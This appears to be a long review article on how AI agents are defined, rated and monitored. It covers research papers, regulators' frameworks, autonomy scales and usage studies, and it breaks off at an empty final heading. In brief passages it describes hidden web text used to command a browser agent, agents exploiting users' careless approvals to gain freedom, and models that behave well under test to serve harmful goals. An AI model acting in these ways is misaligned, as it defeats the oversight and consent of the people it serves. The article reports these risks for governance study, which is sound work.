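By the middle of 2026, government bodies in Singapore, Britain and the United States had published their own accounts of what an AI agent is. Three years earlier, only a small number of researchers were working on the subject. Officials now use some of those researchers' vocabulary, but they took up the subject when they did mostly because AI agent products had appeared. Those products also narrowed what people mean by "agent".

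### Three strands meet

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep capable AI systems from acting against human interests, were writing about goal-seeking programs long before 2023. Steve Omohundro wrote about instrumental goals in 2008, and two OpenAI researchers published the boat-racing example in 2016. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and others showed that a program trained on the right objective may still pursue something else when its environment changes. These researchers mostly studied games, simulations and hypothetical future machines, and they rarely asked who would be harmed.

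FAccT researchers asked that question constantly, but usually about systems already in use. By 2022 many wanted to act sooner. Chan and colleagues treat the taxonomies of failures and harms published that year as part of an effort to anticipate harm. They add that researchers can get this wrong by believing exaggerated claims about a model or by underestimating what it will soon be able to do.

Meanwhile, software companies were connecting language models to tools. In 2022 the start-up Adept announced ACT-1, a system in development that was supposed to find and buy an item online in response to one typed command. In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT plug-ins for a web browser and for other companies' services. AutoGPT followed within days. Given a high-level goal, it has a language model repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Chan and colleagues had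 released the first version of their paper in February, so AutoGPT gave them a late example but cannot have prompted their argument.

The paper's 22 authors came from both research communities. Shalaleh Rismani had worked on the harm taxonomy led by Renee Shelby. Other authors included Langosco; David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who had studied hidden incentives in recommenders; and John Burden of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Alan Chan acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and Yawen Duan acknowledged funding from Longview Philanthropy. All three organizations have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Other authors were funded by a British research council, the Leverhulme Trust and a Marshall Scholarship. These backgrounds and funding sources help explain why a paper at a fairness conference discusses reward hacking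 and instrumental goals alongside the concentration of power in the technology industry, though they don't show that donors shaped the argument.

### Making agents visible

A year later, three of the same authors and nine others returned to FAccT with *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which addresses the more practical question of who will know where agents are and what they are doing once they are in use. The paper condenses the four characteristics into one sentence, defining agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to reach them. This definition no longer requires the goals to be quantifiable. In the paper, "visibility" means information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

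They give the example of a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent reads résumés, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and later assesses the people it chose. Bias could enter at any of these stages and become entrenched before anybody noticed, and the worst of it might appear only when someone compares many companies. Testing the underlying model before release would not be enough, because users later add their own instructions and tools.

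The first proposal is an agent identifier, a label that shows others they are dealing with an agent and, in some versions, which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text at the top of a request to a bank's computer. The designers of such a scheme have to decide which actions need a label, who can read it and whether it identifies a particular agent. An identifier could also lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying model's safety test results, the tools the agent can use, the goal its user set and the companies involved. If people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, to investigate or shut it down. A bank could also refuse requests from agents that do not meet its security standards.

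In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. This does not require anyone to keep records, just as a messaging service can delete an abusive message automatically without storing people's chats. It catches only problems that software can recognise at once, such as an agent exceeding a spending cap, using a forbidden tool or leaking sensitive data. Comparing several agents can reveal more. If a group of pricing agents colludes, each may look innocent alone, but their prices will move together. If an agent makes an unusually large payment or creates a great many sub-agents to do parts of its task, a monitor could also pause it until the user confirms.

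Activity logs record what goes into an agent and what comes out, so investigators can trace a harm afterwards. A deployer can log everything, while a shop or bank the agent deals with sees only its own part of the exchange. Logging is harder when harms are delayed, because the records may have to outlast the agent, and if a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, investigators may have to treat the two as one.

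In the hiring example, applicants would know from an identifier that they were dealing with an agent. Monitoring would probably not detect the bias, because no single rejection breaks a clear rule. The bias might show up in logs kept for years and compared across companies.

If agents do someone's shopping, correspondence and banking, logs that detailed would also come close to a record of that person's life, which a company or government could abuse. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting information in proportion to the risk, giving most parties only aggregated statistics, and releasing identifiable records only to those who show a compelling need. Business customers were pushing for less logging. Some cloud providers already offered to keep no logs for certain customers, though Google's version kept them for 72 hours.

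People can avoid all three measures by running a downloadable model themselves. Cloud companies might notice someone running thousands of agents on rented machines, but a malicious user running a few agents on a private computer would be much harder to find. The paper offers these measures as options for further study and does not call for governments to impose them immediately.

Other publications took up both the subject and the proposals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, appeared in April, between the paper's release and the conference. It covers agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user in line with the user's expectations, so it gives as much attention to the person relying on the system as to the people the system affects. In October, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment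 Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support agent identifiers that also indicate which developer is accountable. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the visibility paper, brought its argument into legal scholarship with *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt points out that an agent can be designed to record its own activities in detail, which in some ways makes it easier to supervise than a human agent. But current agents act too quickly and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision to work, and they remain black boxes.

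### Agents become a product

Companies began to market agents heavily in late 2024. In October, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI followed with Operator, which used a web browser on a person's behalf. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists several launches from the autumn of 2025, when Google released a model for using computers, Anthropic and OpenAI released kits for building agents, and Salesforce announced "the Agentic Enterprise". The ICO notes that some observers hoped agents would finally repay the money invested in generative AI. The word "agent" also helped sell products, and the ICO found sellers applying it to chatbots that weren't connected to any outside tool.

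Academic interest rose at the same time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that more than twice as many papers on Google Scholar mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. The increase partly reflects a change in terminology, since a researcher who wrote about "autonomous systems" in 2022 might have chosen "agentic AI" for the same work in 2025. Of the 30 widely used agents in the index, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

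Research on governing agents followed the same pattern. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers found in a search covering 2020 to 2025. Sixteen were published in 2025, and the five earlier ones include the two FAccT papers by Chan and others.

Researchers had defined agency, described its risks and proposed identifiers, monitoring and logs before the large launches, so those ideas did not come from the launches. The surge in papers coincided with the launches, and two conference papers are unlikely to have caused it. In explaining why it took up agentic AI, the ICO describes technology companies' plans and announcements, and says that technical advances "combined with the market attention" required it to understand the field.

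### What officials mean by an agent

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in general. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. The ICO published its report in January 2026 and describes it as early thinking about how existing law applies, not formal guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. The table compares their wording with the four characteristics from 2023.

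| Source | Key wording | Characteristics it picks up | What it asks of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "varying levels of autonomy" | Directness of impact | Legal duties that depend mainly on the use, including human oversight of high-risk systems |
| IMDA | "independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" | Underspecification, directness of impact, long-term planning | Voluntary limits on each agent, a traceable identity, human approval of important steps |
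| ICO | "autonomously pursue goals" | Underspecification (by name), directness of impact, long-term planning | Existing legal duties on personal data and automated decisions |
| NIST | "agents capable of autonomous actions" | Directness of impact | Nothing compulsory; voluntary standards to come |

The AI Act's phrase is part of its definition of any AI system, not just agents. The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use whether a simple scoring program or an agent does it. Human oversight of a high-risk system must then suit its level of autonomy, among other things. In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that the draft Act did not cover the development of agentic systems. That is now only partly true, because the final Act also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to Raji and Bashir, though, neither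 the EU nor the United States has a governance framework specifically for agentic AI.

Singapore's IMDA gives the most detailed account. It separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how much freedom it has to decide how to reach a goal. For example, a software engineering agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. One that may browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at every step has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA's "autonomy" therefore includes much of what Chan and colleagues called underspecification. A company can reduce an agent's autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure to follow.

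IMDA makes a recommendation for each part. Companies should give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and should block forbidden tools outright, since an agent may not obey a written instruction to avoid them. They should require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Each agent should have a unique identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. IMDA also tells companies to log and monitor what agents do. Its guidance therefore includes all three of the 2024 visibility proposals in some form, but it focuses mainly on companies keeping track of their own agents. Chan and Ezell also wanted outsiders to be able to recognise them. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined still do not tell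 people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

Ideas in the framework also reached officials indirectly. IMDA adapted its description of an agent from the International AI Safety Report and took its distinction between action-space and autonomy from the World Economic Forum. The framework also cites consultancies and software companies. More than 60 companies commented on the first version before IMDA revised it in May 2026.

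The 2023 paper left a clearer trace in Britain. The ICO lists five measures by which researchers assess agents: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world), goal complexity, generality and underspecification. It defines underspecification as how far an agent can get to a goal without being told which method to use, which is almost exactly Chan and colleagues' definition. The ICO's footnote instead credits a 2020 machine-learning paper, which uses the term differently, to mean that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for their own definition, so the ICO's wording probably comes from them, directly or through a later author. Another chapter of the ICO's report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, lists "collective disempowerment", a phrase Chan and colleagues had used as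 a heading, among the harms outside its scope.

Underspecification also creates the main legal difficulty the ICO describes. Data protection law requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for using personal information and to use no more than that purpose requires. An organisation that gives an agent an open-ended goal does not know in advance what information the agent will seek, so it may be tempted to state a purpose broad enough to cover anything, which the law does not allow. The agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody asked for. For instance, an agent that plans a household's meals could work out that somebody has diabetes, and health information has extra legal protection.

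The ICO responds by applying existing duties to the organisation that uses the agent. The organisation must have a justifiable reason for each kind of personal information the agent can reach, and it cannot justify access just because the information might be useful later. If the risk to people is high, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. When an agent makes an important decision about someone, the organisation must tell them and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These duties are binding, but they applied to automated decisions before anyone spoke of agentic AI.

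NIST has the shortest definition and imposes no duties. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the center had asked in January for information about the security of agents. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with one another, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* expresses concern that people will be slow to adopt agents they cannot trust or connect to other systems, and lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the initiative's aims. Chan and colleagues had listed commercial and national competition among the pressures that would increase agency,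 and in this case that pressure is official policy.

These texts retain very little of goal-directedness in its original sense, the pursuit of a quantifiable objective. Singapore's framework and the ICO's report concentrate on language models with tools, so they describe goals that a user sets in ordinary language. Products had changed the typical case that people had in mind. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time, the leading example of delayed harm in 2023, has no such user and falls outside the main subject of the new guidance on agents.

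### How the forecast has fared

In 2023, Chan and colleagues expected algorithmic systems to keep becoming more agentic, but they said they were not claiming that systems significantly more agentic than ACT-1 would arrive soon.

Agents improved quickly between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, the visibility paper described them as sometimes struggling with simple tasks. Staufer and colleagues report that by 2025 agents had begun to write scientific papers that passed peer review. In February 2026, NIST wrote that agents "work autonomously for hours", write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

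Deployment has grown quickly too, although the figures come from consultancies with an interest in the market. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62 percent said they were at least experimenting with agents. KPMG figures that Raji and Bashir quote show deployment rising from 11 percent of organisations in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third. An experiment may involve only a few employees, so neither survey measures how much work agents do.

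The forecast was less accurate about the source of some of the new agency. Chan and colleagues thought it might emerge unplanned as models grew. Unplanned gains may well have contributed, but for the launches of 2024 and 2025, companies deliberately trained models to operate computers, connected them to tools and advertised the result. The increase is therefore easier to attribute to particular decisions than the idea of emergent agency suggested.

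Businesses do not always give their agents as much agency as they could. Dayos, the subject of an IMDA case study, replaced its internal IT help desk software with an agent. For about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and carries it out without an engineer if the employee who asked agrees. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and software releases. Dayos set these limits by asking how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The company plans to reconsider some of the prohibited tasks as safeguards improve.

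## Rating agency on several scales, and how well it can be measured

Dayos matched its agent's limits to the risk of each task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) apply a similar idea to whole systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They split agency into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that each needs its own kind of oversight. A single score for agency could be the same for a self-driving car and a general-purpose assistant, even though the car can injure people and the assistant can be used in almost any line of work.

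### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started from seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They grade agency on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy as the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity depends on how many steps, subgoals, trade-offs and constraints a goal involves, and generality depends on the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well. The table gives shortened definitions for three of the dimensions.

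| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over at any time | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
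| 3 | Performs most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive skills |
| 4 | Performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
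| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

The autonomy scale is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider its top level, full autonomy, undesirable unless a system's effects stay wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and it reliably does what people want.

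Efficacy takes two steps to work out. An assessor first judges how much the agent can change in its environment, from nothing (it only observes) to nearly everything. The assessor then asks what kind of environment it is. In a simulated environment, such as a game, an operator can usually reset everything. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical environment it acts on material objects directly, sometimes irreversibly. The two answers together give the level:

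| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Each step down or to the right adds one level, except for agents that only observe. An agent with minor powers over a physical machine is therefore rated E.3, the same as an agent with substantial influence over people's decisions.

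The matrix has no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software. An agent that deletes a company's live database needs no human intermediary and may destroy the data permanently, but it does not touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example of a system that executes market trades worth millions raises the same difficulty. They describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility might improve it.

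They then rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy but differ on every other scale. AlphaGo chooses its moves alone while people start and end the games, and Claude carries out long series of actions in a web browser and other software without direct supervision. The Waymo car has the most autonomy and efficacy of the four systems because it moves among pedestrians without a driver, but it is less general than a chatbot from 2022, since it can only drive.

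Some of these ratings could have been different. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo E.1 because it cannot change the rules of Go. But they also say that it completely masters its environment, which sounds like comprehensive impact. An assessor who counted only the position on the board might reasonably rate it E.3, the same as Claude.

Each dimension is meant to determine a different aspect of oversight. Autonomy determines how closely people should monitor an agent. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be, from basic controls in a simulation to full impact assessments for robots and for software that runs critical infrastructure.

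Goal complexity determines how to check that an agent does what people want. An assessor can compare a program's summary of a document with one a person wrote. A long plan with competing aims is harder to judge, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest methods such as interpretability, an attempt to infer a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Generality determines who should make the rules. A road-safety regulator can oversee a car, but an agent that works in many sectors can spread a fault from one to another.

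A profile can quickly go out of date, because giving a chatbot a web browser, memory or a hundred million users will raise one or more of its ratings even if the underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour regularly reappraising each deployment. They also concede that there is no settled way to measure the four dimensions. For goal complexity, one candidate is the time a person would need for the longest tasks the agent reliably completes. Another is the length of the shortest possible description of the goal, which is mathematically precise, but no general procedure can compute it.

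### Autonomy as a design decision

OpenAI had tried a similar decomposition in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defined agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. It divided "agenticness", the degree to which a system does this, into four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the ability to adapt to unexpected circumstances, and the ability to act independently. None of these corresponds fully to efficacy, since a program that plays a very complicated video game could be highly agentic by OpenAI's definition without affecting anything outside the game.

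Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate only autonomy, based on what is left for the user to do. The user is whoever made the request, and may be another AI agent. They illustrate every level with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are also the same at every level.

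| Level | User's role | How user and agent handle the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked |
| L2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work; the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences; the user can pause or redirect it but may be unable to take over |
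| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a password, a blocked step or consent to something consequential |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues conclude from this that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which does not simply follow from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Singapore's framework makes a similar distinction between autonomy and action-space.

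One proposal is for an independent body to issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it never exceeds a given level of autonomy, such as L3. The body would run private tests and, if satisfied, certify that level as the agent's maximum when used with a specific set of tools in a specific environment. Changing either could invalidate the certificate. The proposal might also correct a weakness in companies' own safety policies. Some of these treat an agent as dangerous only once it can complete a task such as earning money entirely alone, even though an agent that needs one click of approval to do the same thing is about as risky.

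The weak point is the user's approval. Feng and colleagues worry that users may approve everything without reading it, and that agents whose aims differ from their users' may exploit this inattention to gain more freedom. An agent could meet the definition of L4 while its user behaves like the observer at L5.

Decades ago, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of this kind for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. That framework, which is for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at each higher level.

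The many scales are easy to confuse. An earlier scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and others names its levels after the AI's role, so the "consultant" at its level 2 is the AI, whereas the consultant at Feng's L3 is the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although by Feng's definition they are already being sold.

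### The scales applied to products

The evidence for that comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues used these schemes to decide which products to study. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to meet four criteria for agency:

- Autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective through long-term planning. In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions.
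- Environmental interaction: it can change things on a computer as well as read them, and chooses which tools to use.
- Generality: it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to be widely used or come from a significant developer, and be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. The 30 products that passed were 12 chat applications, 13 platforms for automating business tasks and 5 agents that operate a browser, computer or phone.

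A test of three tool calls is clear but easy to pass. A program that looks up a date, checks a calendar and sends an invitation would pass it, as would one that works for hours on a software project, so the test can separate agents from ordinary chatbots but cannot rank the agents.

Staufer and colleagues used Feng's levels to rate products and found that most cover a range. Chat assistants that wait for the next message sit at L1 to L3. Browser agents reach L4 or L5, and in two of the five the user cannot intervene during a task. Business platforms are at L1 or L2 while an employee is designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spans L2 to L4, so a user may not expect a request typed into a familiar chat window to have consequences elsewhere.

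The index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each product, or 240 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Information was missing most often for business platforms (66 percent of fields) and browser agents (60 percent), the groups with the highest autonomy, and least often for chat applications (44 percent). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields.

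Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Other developers published no safety evaluations or relied on tests of the underlying model without its tools, memory and permissions. Perplexity's Comet browser, rated L4 to L5, had no published safety evaluation, and security researchers had shown that attackers could give it commands through text hidden in a web page.

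An empty field does not prove that a company skipped a test, because the researchers read public documents and did not test the products. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An observer can count how often an agent asks for permission, but it is harder to tell how strongly the agent is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. The paper measures goal-directedness by how much attributing a goal helps with that prediction.

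They give the example of a mouse that can go left or right. Cheese lies on one side, with equal probability, and the mouse can see where. It goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Propose a goal. Here the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything further. The probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The number β is 0 for a mouse that ignores the cheese, and it grows without limit as the mouse becomes more reliable.
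3. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Score the prediction by taking the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score for predicting by coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its movements are equally predictable from the location of the cheese. Doubling the rewards does not change the score, which is always 0 for a goal that the system cannot affect. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

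If the goal is unknown, a computer can search many candidate goals and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender that may be influencing its users' tastes in some unknown direction. The calculation requires running different behaviours in the environment, so records of what the recommender did are not enough. A platform would have to experiment on its users or build a faithful simulation of them.

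The researchers tried the measure on a program crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The program's score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. The score for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

Goal-directedness is harder to measure in language models. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input looks perfectly goal-directed if the investigator may choose "produce exactly this output" as the goal, so measuring a model against its own text reveals little. Measuring it against outcomes in the world works only if the investigator thinks of the right ones, and a low score may mean only that the system has a goal nobody checked. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also found the most rigorous definitions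 hard to compute in realistic settings. They proposed testing whether behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple reward functions, but they too tested the idea in toy environments.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a narrower question that they could put to real models. They wanted to know whether a model makes full use of the abilities it has, and they defined its goal-directedness as

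(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. Suppose that random choices gave an average tower of 15 cm, that the model's measuring skill was good enough for 17 cm, and that it built 16.5 cm. Its score would be 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm. A model that measured poorly but did its best would score 1. To estimate the height each model's skill allowed, the researchers had it measure blocks as a separate task, then simulated the towers it could have built with that accuracy.

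They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, though not enough to bring out its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the test measures something stable.

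The tests date from March and April 2025, so that order is now only of historical interest. The researchers also had to leave out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The interpretation is open to question too, because developers often train models to be brief, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity very effectively.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the inside of a model as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. It chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every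 time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to detect what the model was representing in its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps to tell whether a model that takes a wrong turn has a faulty map or is not pursuing the right goal.

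Examining a model's internals matters for safety because a model with harmful goals might behave well in a test if that served those goals. However, reading a coarse map inside a modest-sized model, when the researchers already knew the goal, is still far from reading the goals of a commercial agent.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Researchers have proposed two ways to measure an agent's autonomy before it is released. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the code that connects a model to its tools, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how a user and an agent interact. They would give the agent a benchmark task with no help, then add approvals, advice and finally collaboration until it passes a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its autonomy level.

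This second test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. If two agents have the same design and never ask for help, but only one succeeds alone, the test gives them different levels, although their developers made the same decision about user involvement. Raising the required success rate would also lower some agents' levels without any change to the agents.

Records of use avoid both problems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Half of Claude Code's turns (the work it does between a user's message and its next stop) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.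 The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that users were giving the agent more freedom for reasons besides its capability, and that existing models could handle more freedom than users gave them.

New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The data are consistent with that interpretation, but they do not show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

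Anthropic has a less complete view of agents that other companies build on its models, because it sees individual tool calls and cannot reliably link them into sessions. It had Claude classify nearly a million of these calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent, and Claude judged 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent). The true figures for involvement are probably lower, since Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none.

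A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, ranging from about five for users whom Claude rated as novices to about twelve for those it rated as experts. The same product therefore acts more independently for people who know more about the task.

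### One coding agent, several ratings

Claude Code is a good test case for the schemes because much is known about how people use it. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. The table applies each scheme's definitions to both settings.

| Scheme | Approval of each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | A.3 or A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.4, G.3 |
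| Shavit and colleagues | Complex goals and environment, high adaptability, little independence | The same, with much more independence |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 or L2 | L3 or L4 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Meets all four criteria | Meets all four criteria |

The schemes agree fairly well on the difficulty and range of the work. Claude Code can divide a software project into many dependent steps, and by April 2026 about a fifth of sessions produced data analysis or written documents, which supports a rating of G.3. OpenAI's scheme leads to a similar description but has no levels to compare.

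The scales differ most on autonomy. The 2025 index requires intermediate autonomy, which Staufer and colleagues take to mean both A.3 and L2. But an agent at A.3 performs most tasks alone, while an agent at L2 shares the planning and the work with its user. If the user has to approve each action, Claude Code could meet L2 but not A.3. The index includes Claude Code because it rates products on what they can do and does not rate each setting separately.

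Feng's levels don't easily fit the division of labour that Anthropic found, in which users make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to Claude. In planning, the user resembles the operator at L1, but the execution is closer to L3 or L4, so an average would describe neither.

An agent's efficacy depends on where it is working. Claude Code can do little harm in an isolated test folder, but with access to a live payment system it could do a great deal without a human intermediary. Whether it would then rate E.3 or E.4 depends on how the assessor handles the missing row in the matrix. The measures of goal-directedness cannot determine efficacy, because they apply to a specified task and the published tests covered mice, blocks and grids.

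### What a regulator could use

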